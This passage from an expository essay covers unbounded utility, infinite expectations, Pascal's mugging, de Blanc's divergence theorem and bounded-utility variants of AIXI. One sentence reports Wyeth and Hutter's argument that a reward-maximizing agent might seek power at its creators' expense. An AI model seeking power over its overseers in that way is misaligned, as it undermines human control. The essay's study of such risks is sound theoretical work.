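The game is therefore worth exactly as much as a guaranteed $4. Under Bernoulli's rule, the game's value also depends on the player's existing wealth. It is about $11 for a player with $1,000 and about $21 for a millionaire.

Logarithmic utility gives these prizes a finite expected utility, but it has no upper limit, so prizes that grow faster can make the expected utility infinite again. Karl Menger made this point in an essay he had essentially completed by 1923 and published in 1934. It appeared in English as *The role of uncertainty in economics* (1979). An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example with prizes of $10^(2^n), which are $100, $10,000, $100 million and so on. Their base-10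 logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each result again adds exactly 1 to the sum. A player with logarithmic utility should give up everything they own for a ticket, since even the worst result leaves them with $100.

HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox* describes how to construct a gamble with infinite expected utility from any utility function that has no upper bound. For every n, such a function assigns some outcome a utility of at least 2^n. A gamble that gives the nth such outcome with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …, however slowly utility grows with money. If every utility instead lies between −M and M, the expected utility of any gamble does too, so it cannot diverge.

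Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, argues that mathematical errors in Menger's paper invalidate his conclusion about logarithmic utility. Peters prefers a resolution based on ergodicity, which concerns whether averages over time match averages over possible results. The recipe does not depend on any mistakes Menger made, and anyone can check the sum in the example.

Theorists now usually state the prizes directly as 2^n units of utility, so it doesn't matter how utility grows with money. The prize could be days in Heaven or, as the economist Robert Aumann suggested, an open-ended activity such as entering a monastery.

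### Infinite values that tie

Ordinary expected utility theory has only one positive infinite value, so it does not distinguish between the gambles in this table. Mark Colyvan devised the Petrograd game and Martin Peterson the Moscow game.

| Gamble | Terms of the sum | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg game | 1 + 1 + 1 + … | +∞ |
| Half a chance of playing it | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + … | +∞ |
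| Petrograd game (every prize is 1 unit higher) | 1.5 + 1.25 + 1.125 + … | +∞ |
| Every prize doubled | 2 + 2 + 2 + … | +∞ |
| Moscow game (the coin has a 40% chance of heads) | 0.8 + 0.96 + 1.152 + … | +∞ |

As Ord points out, these ties conflict with basic principles of choice. An agent should prefer a gamble that pays more whatever happens, and should prefer a higher chance of something good to a lower one. But an agent who looks only at expected utility has no reason to choose the Petrograd game over the original, or to choose playing the game for certain over a 50% chance of playing it. It would even be indifferent between playing for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of playing and a 99% chance of losing a trillion units, since the loss subtracts only a finite amount from infinity.

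Dominance can break some of these ties. It ranks the Petrograd game above the St. Petersburg game, because the Petrograd game pays more no matter how many tosses it takes to get a head. But suppose we alter the Petrograd game so that it pays one unit less than the St. Petersburg game if the first head comes on the 100th toss. Then neither game dominates the other. The altered game is still better in every other case, and the exception has a probability of 1 in 2^100, so a good theory should presumably rank it higher. Such examples have led theorists to propose new ways of ranking infinite gambles.

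### The Pasadena game

With both gains and losses, expected utility may not even be infinite. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing expectations*, introduced the Pasadena game, which again ends with the first head. If that takes n tosses, the payoff is (−1)^(n−1) × 2^n/n. The player gains 2 units for heads on the first toss, loses 2 for heads on the second, gains 8/3 on the third, loses 4 on the fourth, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

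1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …,

which converges to ln 2, or about 0.69. Now take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original series. The total is now about 0.35, although every original term still appears exactly once.

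Other orders can give any total, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. To get a total of 3, for example, one adds gains until the sum passes 3, which takes 57 of them, then subtracts 1/2, adds gains until the sum passes 3 again, subtracts 1/4, and so on. The terms shrink towards zero, so the running total approaches 3. This cannot happen in the St. Petersburg game, where all the terms are positive and every order gives infinity.

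Nover and Hájek argue that the coin does not supply a right order for adding the terms, even though a first toss comes before a second. Suppose the organizers write each payoff on a card, drop the cards and pick them up in a different order. The game is still the same, because the payoff in each case has not changed. The tosses could also be replaced by dividing a line into segments of length 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, arranging them in any order, and throwing a dart at the line. The payoffs and probabilities would be the same, but the outcomes would have no order in time.

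Nover and Hájek conclude that the Pasadena game's expectation does not exist, so an agent cannot use expected utility to decide whether to play. The same problem affects even easy comparisons. Every payoff in the Altadena game is one unit higher than the corresponding payoff in the Pasadena game, so the Altadena game is plainly better, but neither game has an expected utility to compare.

The Pasadena game requires utility to be unbounded both above and below. If utility had only a lower bound, the probability-weighted losses in any gamble would have a finite sum, so its expected utility would be either finite or plus infinity. No gamble would then have an undefined expected utility, but all gambles with infinite expected utility would still tie.

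### How the infinity spreads

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game, arguing that anyone who offers it is a liar because no bank has unlimited funds. The bank could reply that it will owe only a finite sum and can raise the money once the coin has landed. In 2012, Hájek and Michael Smithson raised a more serious difficulty for Jeffrey's argument, which is that the problem arises even if the agent does not believe the offer.

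Suppose an agent has a credence of one in a trillion that, if it drinks tea this morning, someone will let it play the game for prizes in utility. Each term in the sum is then a trillionth of a unit. Every trillion terms add another unit, so the sum grows without limit and drinking tea has infinite expected utility. If the agent has the same credence about drinking coffee, or about setting fire to the kitchen, those options have infinite expected utility too. All three options then tie, whatever the ordinary differences between them.

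The agent can ignore the game only if its probability is exactly the same whatever the agent does. If drinking tea makes the game even slightly more likely, that difference in probability multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so the agent must drink tea whatever the alternatives are. Similarly, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing the Pasadena game leaves an option's expected utility undefined.

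Cromwell's rule makes divergence harder to avoid but does not by itself force it. An agent could doubt large prizes more than small ones, with a credence of 1/2^n that anyone would pay a prize of 2^n units. The terms would then be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. But such an agent must give credence 0 to the claim that the benefactor will honour *every* prize. If it gave that claim a credence of one in a trillion, its credence in each separate payment could never fall below one in a trillion, and the sum would diverge again. So an agent with unbounded utility can keep its expected utilities finite only by giving credence 0 to a claim that anyone can state in a sentence. A theorem about computable hypotheses generalizes this conflict with Cromwell's rule.

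### Pascal's mugging

A single finite payoff can also dominate an agent's choices, without any infinite sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The number 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

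The post argues that a common formal version of Occam's razor provides no protection. This version assigns a hypothesis a lower probability when the shortest computer program that describes it is longer. But a short program can define an enormous number, so the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability falls. Even if the probability were a decimal point followed by enough zeros to fill the Bible and then a 1, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it would barely reduce that number. Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI that calculated this way, because it would lack whatever instinct makes people laugh the stranger off.

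*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), the dialogue on which Kosonen based the case of the stranger and the happy days, turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with 2,000 times that amount. Pascal refuses because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then says that he can provide any finite amount of utility by magic. Pascal gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) to the mugger's having this power and keeping whatever promise he makes. Because this credence is the same for promises of every size, Pascal can no longer object that larger promises are less likely to be kept. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, and a promise of 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days is worth 100 days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet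 for an expected gain of 99 days.

In general, an agent should give up a good worth c for a probability p of a prize worth U whenever p × U is greater than c. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that an agent who maximizes expected value is reckless if and only if there is no upper bound on value. An agent is reckless if, for any sure good and any chance above zero, however small, it would prefer that chance of some large enough finite prize to the sure good.

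A bound on utility prevents the mugging only if the bound is low enough. Under the earlier function v(n) = n/(n + 10,000), Pascal should refuse. The function n/(n + 10^20) also stays below 1, but under it he should still pay. One day has a utility of about 10^−20, and the promised 10^18 days have a utility of about 0.0099. When multiplied by his credence, the utility of the promised days is worth about 99 days. Kosonen likewise notes that the problem arises for an agent whose utility has a very high upper bound.

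One objection is that the chance of getting the same reward by refusing the mugger cancels the chance of getting it by paying, but this holds only if the two are equally likely. If Pascal thinks refusing is 90% as likely as paying to bring the 10^18 days, paying still has an expected advantage of 10 days, minus the one day the wallet is worth. Peter Baumann objected in 2009 that Pascal's credence should fall faster than the promises grow, which would work but means changing Pascal's probabilities. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

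Expected utility maximizers often defend their rule by saying that it does best in the long run, because results average out over many choices. Kosonen uses a variant of the mugging to show the limits of this defence. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a biased coin. If humanity accepts and the coin lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next offer. Humanity can accept about 20 million offers over a billion years, and the chance of even one head is one in a googolplex, or 1 in 10^(10^100). The reward for heads is a thousand googolplex happy planets, so accepting every offer maximizes expected utility. But accepting every offer almost certainly leads to a billion years of torture. A policy of refusing would almost certainly turn out better, so the long-run defence supports refusing. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the supernatural offers with small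 chances that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future, so an agent cannot dismiss every case of this kind as fantasy.

### Pascal's wager

In Pascal's wager, the prize itself is infinite. Duncan (2003) sets out the calculation, where p is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite utilities:

EU(believe) = (∞ × p) + f₁(1 − p) = ∞

EU(do not believe) = f₂p + f₃(1 − p), which is finite.

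The conclusion holds for any positive p only because the prize is infinite. The first premise Hájek lists is that a rational person must assign a positive probability to God's existence. This is an instance of the open-mindedness that Cromwell's rule requires.

The wager is easier than the mugging to counter with rival possibilities. If some other god might reward only atheists with infinite bliss, disbelief also has infinite expected utility, so the two options tie. The mugging involves finite prizes, so the expected utilities of paying and refusing would rarely be equal.

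| Problem | Payoffs | Expected utility | What a bound on utility does |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Petersburg game | Infinitely many, all finite | +∞ | Any bound makes it finite |
| Pascal's mugging | One huge finite prize | Finite | Only a low enough bound helps |
| Pascal's wager | One infinite prize | +∞ | Any bound excludes the prize |

Beckstead and Thomas treat the St. Petersburg game and Pascal's wager as separate problems, but their notion of recklessness connects the wager with the mugging. A reckless agent prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize to a given sure good. If it also thinks Heaven is better than every finite prize, it should prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of Heaven to the same chance of that prize, and therefore to the sure good. The agent can avoid this conclusion by denying that any outcome has infinite value, but the St. Petersburg game and the mugging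 involve only finite prizes, so it would still face both.

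## Unbounded utility and priors that exclude no computable hypothesis

Cromwell's rule requires an agent to give some credence to every claim that logic doesn't rule out, but it doesn't specify how much. Universal priors specify the amount for every hypothesis that a computer program can express. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved that an agent with such a prior and a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if the utility function is bounded. According to *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the mugging with de Blanc and two others in the summer of 2006.

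### Programs and universal priors

A function is computable if some program gives the right output for every input after a finite number of steps. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so one can list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. A program's index is its place in this list. Many programs run forever on some inputs and so express no complete hypothesis. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs, so nobody can reliably remove them from the list.

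A computable hypothesis is a program that takes an agent's actions as input and returns what the agent will observe. In the prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The length of the shortest program for a hypothesis is its Kolmogorov complexity. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, uses this prior to weight all computable environments. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI isn't computable, so no computer could run it exactly.

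Such a prior is appealing because an agent can learn so much with it. Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence of symbols, and an agent with Solomonoff's prior predicts each one. The agent's error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A bound in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) implies that these errors add up to at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, over the whole sequence, so they must shrink towards zero.

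A universal prior also avoids some troublesome zero probabilities. A statistician who spreads credence evenly over all possible biases of a coin gives credence 0 to the coin landing heads forever, and no finite run of heads can change that. Solomonoff's prior gives the same claim positive credence, because a short program prints "heads" forever. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, counts this ability to confirm universal generalizations as an advantage over most classical continuous priors.

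Two well-known criticisms of the prior are that its weights depend on the choice of programming language and that they can't be computed. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that computable approximations lose the guarantee of universal convergence that made the prior attractive. These are serious problems for anyone who wants an objective starting point for science, but they don't weaken de Blanc's theorem, which holds for any standard programming language and doesn't require the prior to be computable.

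Even a universal prior gives no weight to most functions on the whole numbers, because there are uncountably many functions and only countably many programs. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagines aliens selling a sealed box that they say can tell whether any given program will halt. No program can do this, so Solomonoff's prior gives the aliens' claim a probability of 0. However many tests the box passes, an agent with this prior will attribute its answers to some program that has been right so far. Hutter argues that universal prediction works well even in uncomputable environments, so the omission may not make forecasts much worse. Adding uncomputable hypotheses would not make expected utilities finite again, because the computable ones already make the sum diverge.

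### A St. Petersburg game inside the prior

Suppose that utility is computable and has no upper limit. A short program can toss a coin until it lands heads, count the number of tosses, n, and then go through all possible outcomes until it finds one worth at least 2^n units. The program can check each outcome because utility is computable, and its search always ends because utility has no upper limit.

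One computable hypothesis is a program that runs a St. Petersburg game with prizes in utility. The game is random, but *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out that a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, so a prior over deterministic programs already covers it. The game therefore has a positive weight in the prior, and even a tiny chance of playing it makes expected utility infinite. If utility has no lower limit either, the same game with losses instead of prizes contributes an infinite expected loss, and the total is undefined.

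The coin isn't essential. Let the nth hypothesis be that the next observation will be the first one on the list worth at least 2^n units. A program for this needs a fixed part, of perhaps 1,000 bits, and about 2 log₂ n more bits to state n. Its weight is then about 2^−1000 / n², and its contribution to expected utility is at least

2^n × 2^−1000 / n² = 2^(n − 1000) / n².

The early terms are tiny, but the payoff doubles at each step while n² grows slowly, so every term from n = 1,020 on is greater than 1.

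An agent could avoid the problem with this particular sequence by using a prior whose probabilities fall faster, such as 1/4^n for the nth hypothesis. But De Blanc's theorem also applies to such priors, as long as a program can compute a positive lower bound on each hypothesis's probability.

### De Blanc's theorem

The environment in the theorem is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent enters a number, which represents an action, and the environment returns another, which represents an observation. The agent has tried finitely many inputs so far and remembers the results. De Blanc makes three assumptions:

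1. Every computable function that agrees with the results so far has a positive probability.
2. There is a computable floor: a program that takes the index of any such hypothesis and returns a positive number no greater than the hypothesis's probability.
3. The utility of observations is unbounded, and some unbounded computable function never exceeds its absolute value.

Let k be any input that the agent has not tried. The expected utility of entering k is the sum, over all hypotheses f, of p(f) × U(f(k)). The theorem is that this sum does not converge. An unbounded computable utility function meets the third assumption, since its absolute value can serve as the lower function. Bounded utility always gives a convergent sum, so a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

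The proof has four steps.

Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on input k, ignoring those that never halt on k. B is well defined and outgrows every computable function. No algorithm can compute it, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs to ignore. B is related to the "busy beaver" numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose instead that some computable function f were at least as large as B from some point on. Adding a big enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is larger than B everywhere. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, there is a program that finds its own index, m, and outputs F(m) whatever its input. This program is one of the first m, so B(m) must be at least F(m), which contradicts F being larger than B everywhere.

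Each program n has a corresponding hypothesis G(n), which turns the program's output into utility. On the inputs already tried, G(n) repeats the known results. On any other input, it runs program n on k and searches for an observation whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as program n's output. If program n halts on k, then G(n) is a computable function that fits all the data, so by the first assumption it has a positive probability.

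For each x, let q(x) be the reciprocal of the smallest positive floor among G(1) to G(x), rounded up. Since q is computable, B(x) exceeds q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, the hypothesis built from the program that outputs B(x) has utility of absolute value at least B(x) and probability at least 1/q(x), so its term in the sum has absolute value at least B(x)/q(x), which is more than 1.

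B grows without limit and each hypothesis gives only a finite utility at k, so infinitely many different hypotheses must be involved. The terms of a convergent series must shrink towards 0, and these do not, so the series does not converge.

### How much the computable floor matters

The blog post *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* tried to refute the theorem with a list of hypotheses whose probabilities are 3/4^i and whose utilities are at most 2^i. The expected utility is then at most 3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3, although utility is unbounded. The counterexample fails, as the post now acknowledges, because the agent's hypotheses must include every computable function that fits the data, not just a convenient list. Even a function on which the laws of physics hold except on one particular date must be included.

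A more instructive proposal in the same discussion was to divide each probability by the payoff. If the nth hypothesis had a probability proportional to 2^−n / (1 + |U|), where U is its utility at k, every hypothesis would have a positive probability and the sum would converge. This breaks only the second assumption, because calculating a floor for program n requires knowing its payoff, and the program might never halt. One commenter concluded that the theorem results from a "weird constraint" and that people "oversell" it.

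The objection is right that positive credence in every deterministic computable hypothesis does not by itself make expected utility diverge. But the constraint is less weird than it looks, because it holds for any prior that depends only on program length, which can be measured without running the program. To violate the constraint, an agent must make hypotheses less probable because of how much utility they yield, which needs its own justification. It must also give a weight of exactly 0 to the random process in the St. Petersburg construction, as must the agent that doubts large prizes more than small ones.

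### Why evidence does not help

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that no finite amount of experience can rule out all the hypotheses that cause the trouble. In this version, the agent alternates forever between acting and receiving a perception from the environment, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far.

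The assumption about utility is that, for every level, some finite sequence of perceptions guarantees at least that much utility, and a program can confirm the guarantee. If such guarantees have no upper limit among the futures still open to the agent, the expected utility of every policy is either plus infinity or undefined. If they have no lower limit, it is either minus infinity or undefined, and if they have neither limit, it is undefined.

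Suppose that the agent has ten years of unremarkable observations. One environment, q, reproduces those ten years exactly and then delivers an enormous payoff. Because q predicted every observation with certainty, its likelihood is 1, and Bayes' theorem gives

P(q | data) = 1 × P(q) / P(data).

Dividing P(q) by P(data) can't make it smaller, since no probability exceeds 1. If the agent gave its ten years of data a prior probability of one in a million, its credence in q is now a million times what it was. The data rule out every hypothesis on which the payoff should have arrived by now. But infinitely many others predict a later payoff, and each of them has gained credence, as have the ordinary hypotheses that fit the data.

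The agent can't rank two untried actions by adding up the probability-weighted differences in their utilities. The environments in the proof deliver their payoffs whatever the agent does, so those payoffs might cancel in the comparison. But there are also computable hypotheses on which only the first action brings the payoff, and others on which only the second does. Applying the same construction to these shows that the weighted differences also include infinitely many terms of at least 1.

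### Caring about more than perceptions

De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The first is to drop the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions. He calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families. The LessWrong wiki's entry on *Pascal's Mugging* warns that readers sometimes mistakenly take the theorem to cover any unbounded utility over outcomes.

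Expected utility does converge for some utility functions of the wider kind. Suppose that the ith program has prior weight 1/2^i and that a world it runs has utility i. Utility is then unbounded, but the weighted sum is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2. However, nobody cares about the index of the program that runs the world. If utility is instead the number of happy people, whether or not the agent ever perceives them, a short program can still create a vast population, and the sum diverges as before.

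Alex Mennen ran into this problem in 2012 when redesigning AIXI. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, utility depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own inputs. Mennen notes that the expected utility sum might not converge if utility is unbounded, and from then on assumes that it is bounded.

### Utility that no program can calculate

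De Blanc's second way to avoid the problem is to use an uncomputable utility function. His example sets the utility of a sequence of perceptions equal to its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility is unbounded, but he writes that its expected value is finite under every policy.

Whether this works depends on the prior. The 2009 paper illustrates its assumptions with a prior that gives the ith program a weight of 1/2^i. The ith program is only about log₂ i bits long, so its output under a simple policy can't be much more complex than that. The sum of log₂ i / 2^i is about 0.73, and the total remains finite after small corrections for the policy and the programming language. But this prior gives later programs far less weight than Solomonoff's does. The 1,000th program is about 10 bits long, so a weight based on its length would be closer to 1/2^10 than to 1/2^1000.

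The example fails under Solomonoff's weights. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that the sum of K(s) × 2^−K(s) over all finite strings s is infinite, where K(s) is the complexity of s. Suppose the sum were a finite number d. Dividing each term by d would give weights that add up to 1 and that a program could approximate from below. Up to a constant factor c, the universal weights 2^−K(s) are at least as large as any other weights of this sort, so K(s)/d could never exceed c, and no string would have a complexity above c × d. But complexity has no upper limit, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs below any given length. Each string corresponds to a sequence of perceptions that ends in an endless run of blanks, so the expected complexity of an agent's perceptions is also infinite.

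An agent that cares about something ordinary, such as the number of happy days, can escape the theorem only if no unbounded computable function lies below its utility function. Its utility for n happy days must then drop below log n for infinitely many values of n, and likewise below log log n and every other unbounded function that a program can calculate. A further drawback is that such an agent would be nearly as indifferent to very large payoffs as one with bounded utility.

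### Fewer hypotheses or a bound

An agent could perhaps consider only some of the computable hypotheses. If it considered only deterministic programs up to some fixed length, its expected utilities would be finite, because there are finitely many such programs and each delivers a finite utility. But it would give a credence of 0 to every hypothesis too complex for the limit, and the payoffs within the limit could still be enormous. Without a limit on length, the agent must deal with the hypotheses that the payoff will be 2^n units, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their programs get longer very slowly as n increases. To keep its expected utilities finite, the agent would have to exclude all but finitely many of these hypotheses or make them much less probable than their simplicity suggests. An agent that updates by conditionalization can never bring back a hypothesis it has excluded.

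The remaining option is to bound utility, which de Blanc says may be the simplest approach. The standard theory of AIXI already does this. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum. An agent's total weighted reward cannot exceed that sum, so its expected utility is finite.

### General utility functions for AIXI

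In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a general utility function on histories of actions and observations. They argue that an agent built to maximize a reward signal might seek power at its creators' expense, and that designers may want to specify its goals more directly.

The change raises the question of how to interpret missing probability. Some programs in AIXI's prior stop making predictions at some point, and no algorithm can filter them all out, so AIXI's probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1. Many researchers treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance, so that it could belong to any continuation of the history. They then value each policy by its worst case, using a formula called the Choquet integral.

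An environment from their paper shows how much this matters. At each step the agent chooses a reward of 1 or 2, but choosing 2 carries a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The reward at step t is multiplied by 1/2^t. Always choosing 1 is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the end of the interaction is treated as death, always choosing 2 is worth only 2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + … = 2/3. If the end is treated as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because no smaller reward exists in this environment. Always choosing 2 is then worth 4/3, which makes it the better policy.

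The Choquet integral can be infinite when utility has no upper limit, so it does not solve the problem of unbounded utility. Wyeth and Hutter instead avoid the problem by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that histories sharing a long enough beginning with an infinite history must have almost the same utility as that history. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth nothing, no policy is best because the agent can always do better by pressing the button a day later.

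Wyeth and Hutter also allow only finitely many actions and observations at each step. Together with continuity, this implies that every utility function they allow is bounded. Suppose one were unbounded. Since there are finitely many possible first steps, utility would be unbounded among the histories that begin with at least one of them. Among those histories, it would be unbounded for some second step, and so on. Following these steps forever gives an infinite history, and for every n, utility is unbounded among the histories that share its first n steps. But by continuity, histories that share enough of its first steps must have utilities close to its own, which is finite, so this is a contradiction.

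The simplest unbounded utility function, u(n) = n for n happy days, therefore lies outside their theory. For every n, an endless happy life shares its first n days with finite lives worth at least n, so no finite utility for the endless life would make u continuous. If an endless life has a utility of 1, the bounded functions n/(n + 10,000) and n/(n + 10^20) both qualify, but under the second, Pascal still gives the mugger his wallet.

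## Stopping the divergence by changing the probabilities

Wyeth and Hutter's agents have finite expected utilities because their utility functions are bounded. Someone who thinks that a million happy lives are a million times as good as one will not want a bound, and may prefer to change the probabilities. An agent can do this in two ways. It can assign a credence of 0 to Pascal's mugger keeping his promise, or it can assign a credence of one in 10 quadrillion but leave that possibility out of the calculation when deciding whether to pay. In the second case, evidence can still raise the agent's credence.

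### Giving infinite games a credence of zero

The simplest proposal is to assign credence 0 to anyone ever offering the St. Petersburg game, or any of its variants, with prizes in utility. Kosonen has heard this suggestion from several people and points out that it doesn't help with Pascal's mugging, where the prize is finite.

Assigning probability zero to the unlimited game is not enough to stop the divergence. Suppose an agent is certain that every benefactor has some limit, so that no prize exceeds 2^N units, but doesn't know what N is. A game with that limit is worth N + 1 units. If the agent's credence in each limit N is 1/2^N, the offer is worth 3 units. But a prior based on program length would give credences roughly proportional to 1/N². The value of the offer is then proportional to the sum of (N + 1)/N², which is infinite, so the agent's expected utility still diverges.

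One remedy is to have beliefs about only finitely many outcomes at a time, so that every expected utility is a finite sum of finite numbers. This is fairly realistic, since nobody ever lists infinitely many possibilities. But a finite list of limits has a largest entry, and it is hard to see why a limit of 2^40 units should be possible and a limit of 2^41 impossible.

A looser rule allows infinitely many outcomes as long as the probability-weighted sum of the absolute values of their utilities is finite. Learning evidence E that had a positive credence multiplies the credence in any outcome by at most 1/P(E), so a finite sum stays finite. An agent who starts with finite expected utilities can therefore keep them, provided it gives credence 0 to every hypothesis that would make the sum infinite.

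Kosonen objects that these zeros are ad hoc, because credences should respond to evidence, and the fact that a game would upset an agent's calculations is not evidence that nobody will offer it. One could counter that Bayesians also argue from bad practical results, for example when they reject incoherent credences because these lead to a Dutch book. Kosonen replies that the guaranteed loss in a Dutch book is only a symptom of holding two opinions about the value of the same bets.

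A defender of the zero probabilities could say that infinite expected utilities are also a symptom of inconsistent beliefs, but Kosonen finds it hard to see what the inconsistency would be. That seems right, because an agent with a credence of one in a trillion in the St. Petersburg game need not violate any axiom of probability, and it has not assigned two different values to the same thing.

Credences of 0 also restrict what an agent can learn. Suppose again that its credence in each limit N is 1/2^N. If a game lasts 20 tosses and the bank pays 2^20 units in full, the agent rules out all the lower limits and sensibly values the next game at 22 units instead of 3. But however many full payments it sees, it will never come to believe that the bank has no limit, because it gave that possibility a credence of 0. An agent with a finite list of limits is worse off. If its list ends at 2^40 and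 the bank pays out 2^41, the agent has seen an event it gave a credence of 0, and conditionalization doesn't tell it what to believe next.

### Leverage penalties

An agent can also give every promise some credence but give less to larger ones. If the credence in a promise of U happy days is never more than c/U, for some constant c, then the promise is never worth more than c days in expectation, and the mugger can't exceed that limit by raising his offer from a quadrillion days to a googolplex.

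In *Pascal's Muggle*, a sequel to the post that named the mugging, Yudkowsky discusses the economist Robin Hanson's reason for such a penalty. Suppose one person in a group of 1,000 holds a button that decides what happens to everyone. A member who knows nothing else should assign a 1 in 1,000 chance to being that person. In a group of a googolplex people, the chance is one in a googolplex. Hanson's penalty therefore applies to *leverage*, the power of one individual over the fates of many. Positions with that much power must be rare, which is a better reason for the penalty than convenience.

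The argument counts people, but Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. To cover that case, the argument would have to count stretches of life instead. If Pascal is going to live for 10^18 days, very few of them can be days on which he decides whether to have the rest.

A probability penalty proportional to the payoff stops a single mugger from winning by naming a larger number, but it doesn't make an infinite sum converge. The table compares two sets of probabilities for prizes of 2^n units.

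| n | Prize | Contribution if the probability is 1/2^n | Contribution if the probability is 1/(n² × 2^n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 1/9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1/100 |
| Sum over all n | | infinite | π²/6, or about 1.64 |

In the third column, each prize is harmless by itself, but together they make up the St. Petersburg game. In the last column, the extra factor of n² makes the series converge. (Those probabilities add up to about 0.58, so the agent wins nothing the rest of the time.)

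Yudkowsky gets the extra factor by combining the leverage penalty with the usual complexity penalty. The result is essentially the prior that avoids de Blanc's theorem by dividing each hypothesis's weight by its payoff.

The combined penalty also prevents an odd kind of haggling. Suppose the agent's credence that the mugger will save N people is exactly 1/N, so paying him $5 saves one life in expectation. If the agent talks him down to saving N/500 people for a penny, its credence rises to 500/N, and paying the penny also saves one life in expectation.

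### Pascal's muggle

The agent in *Pascal's Muggle* refuses to pay a mugger who promises to save a googolplex lives. The agent still refuses after the mugger tears open the sky and other people see it too, because its prior probability of having so much influence was about one in a googolplex, and a hole in the sky is nowhere near enough evidence to overcome that. Yudkowsky compares such a prior to a credence of 0, which no evidence can change.

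How much evidence would be enough? One bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. To bring a prior of 10^−100 up to even odds, the agent needs evidence that is about 10^100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, which is

log₂(10^100) = 100 × log₂ 10 ≈ 332 bits.

On the decibel scale this is 1,000 decibels, or reports from 50 of the independent astronauts.

Sometimes 332 bits of evidence are easy to get. Anyone who tosses a fair coin 332 times and writes down the results ends up believing that a sequence occurred whose prior probability was about 10^−100. The mugger's claim is different because, like the claim about green cheese, it has a rival hypothesis that predicts the same evidence. If the agent gives a credence of one in a trillion to a perfect illusion of everything a real Matrix Lord could show it, its credence in the mugger's claim can't exceed about 10^−88.

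Even an agent that ignored the possibility of illusions could not gather enough evidence in a century to overcome a prior of one in a googolplex. It would need about 3.3 × 10^100 bits of evidence. A century of sensory input at a megabit per second is about 3 × 10^15 binary digits. If each digit has at least a one in a trillion chance of being an error, it can multiply the odds by at most about a trillion, and the whole century can multiply them by at most about 10^(4 × 10^16). Yudkowsky's ceiling of 10^(10^26) is far higher but still much too low.

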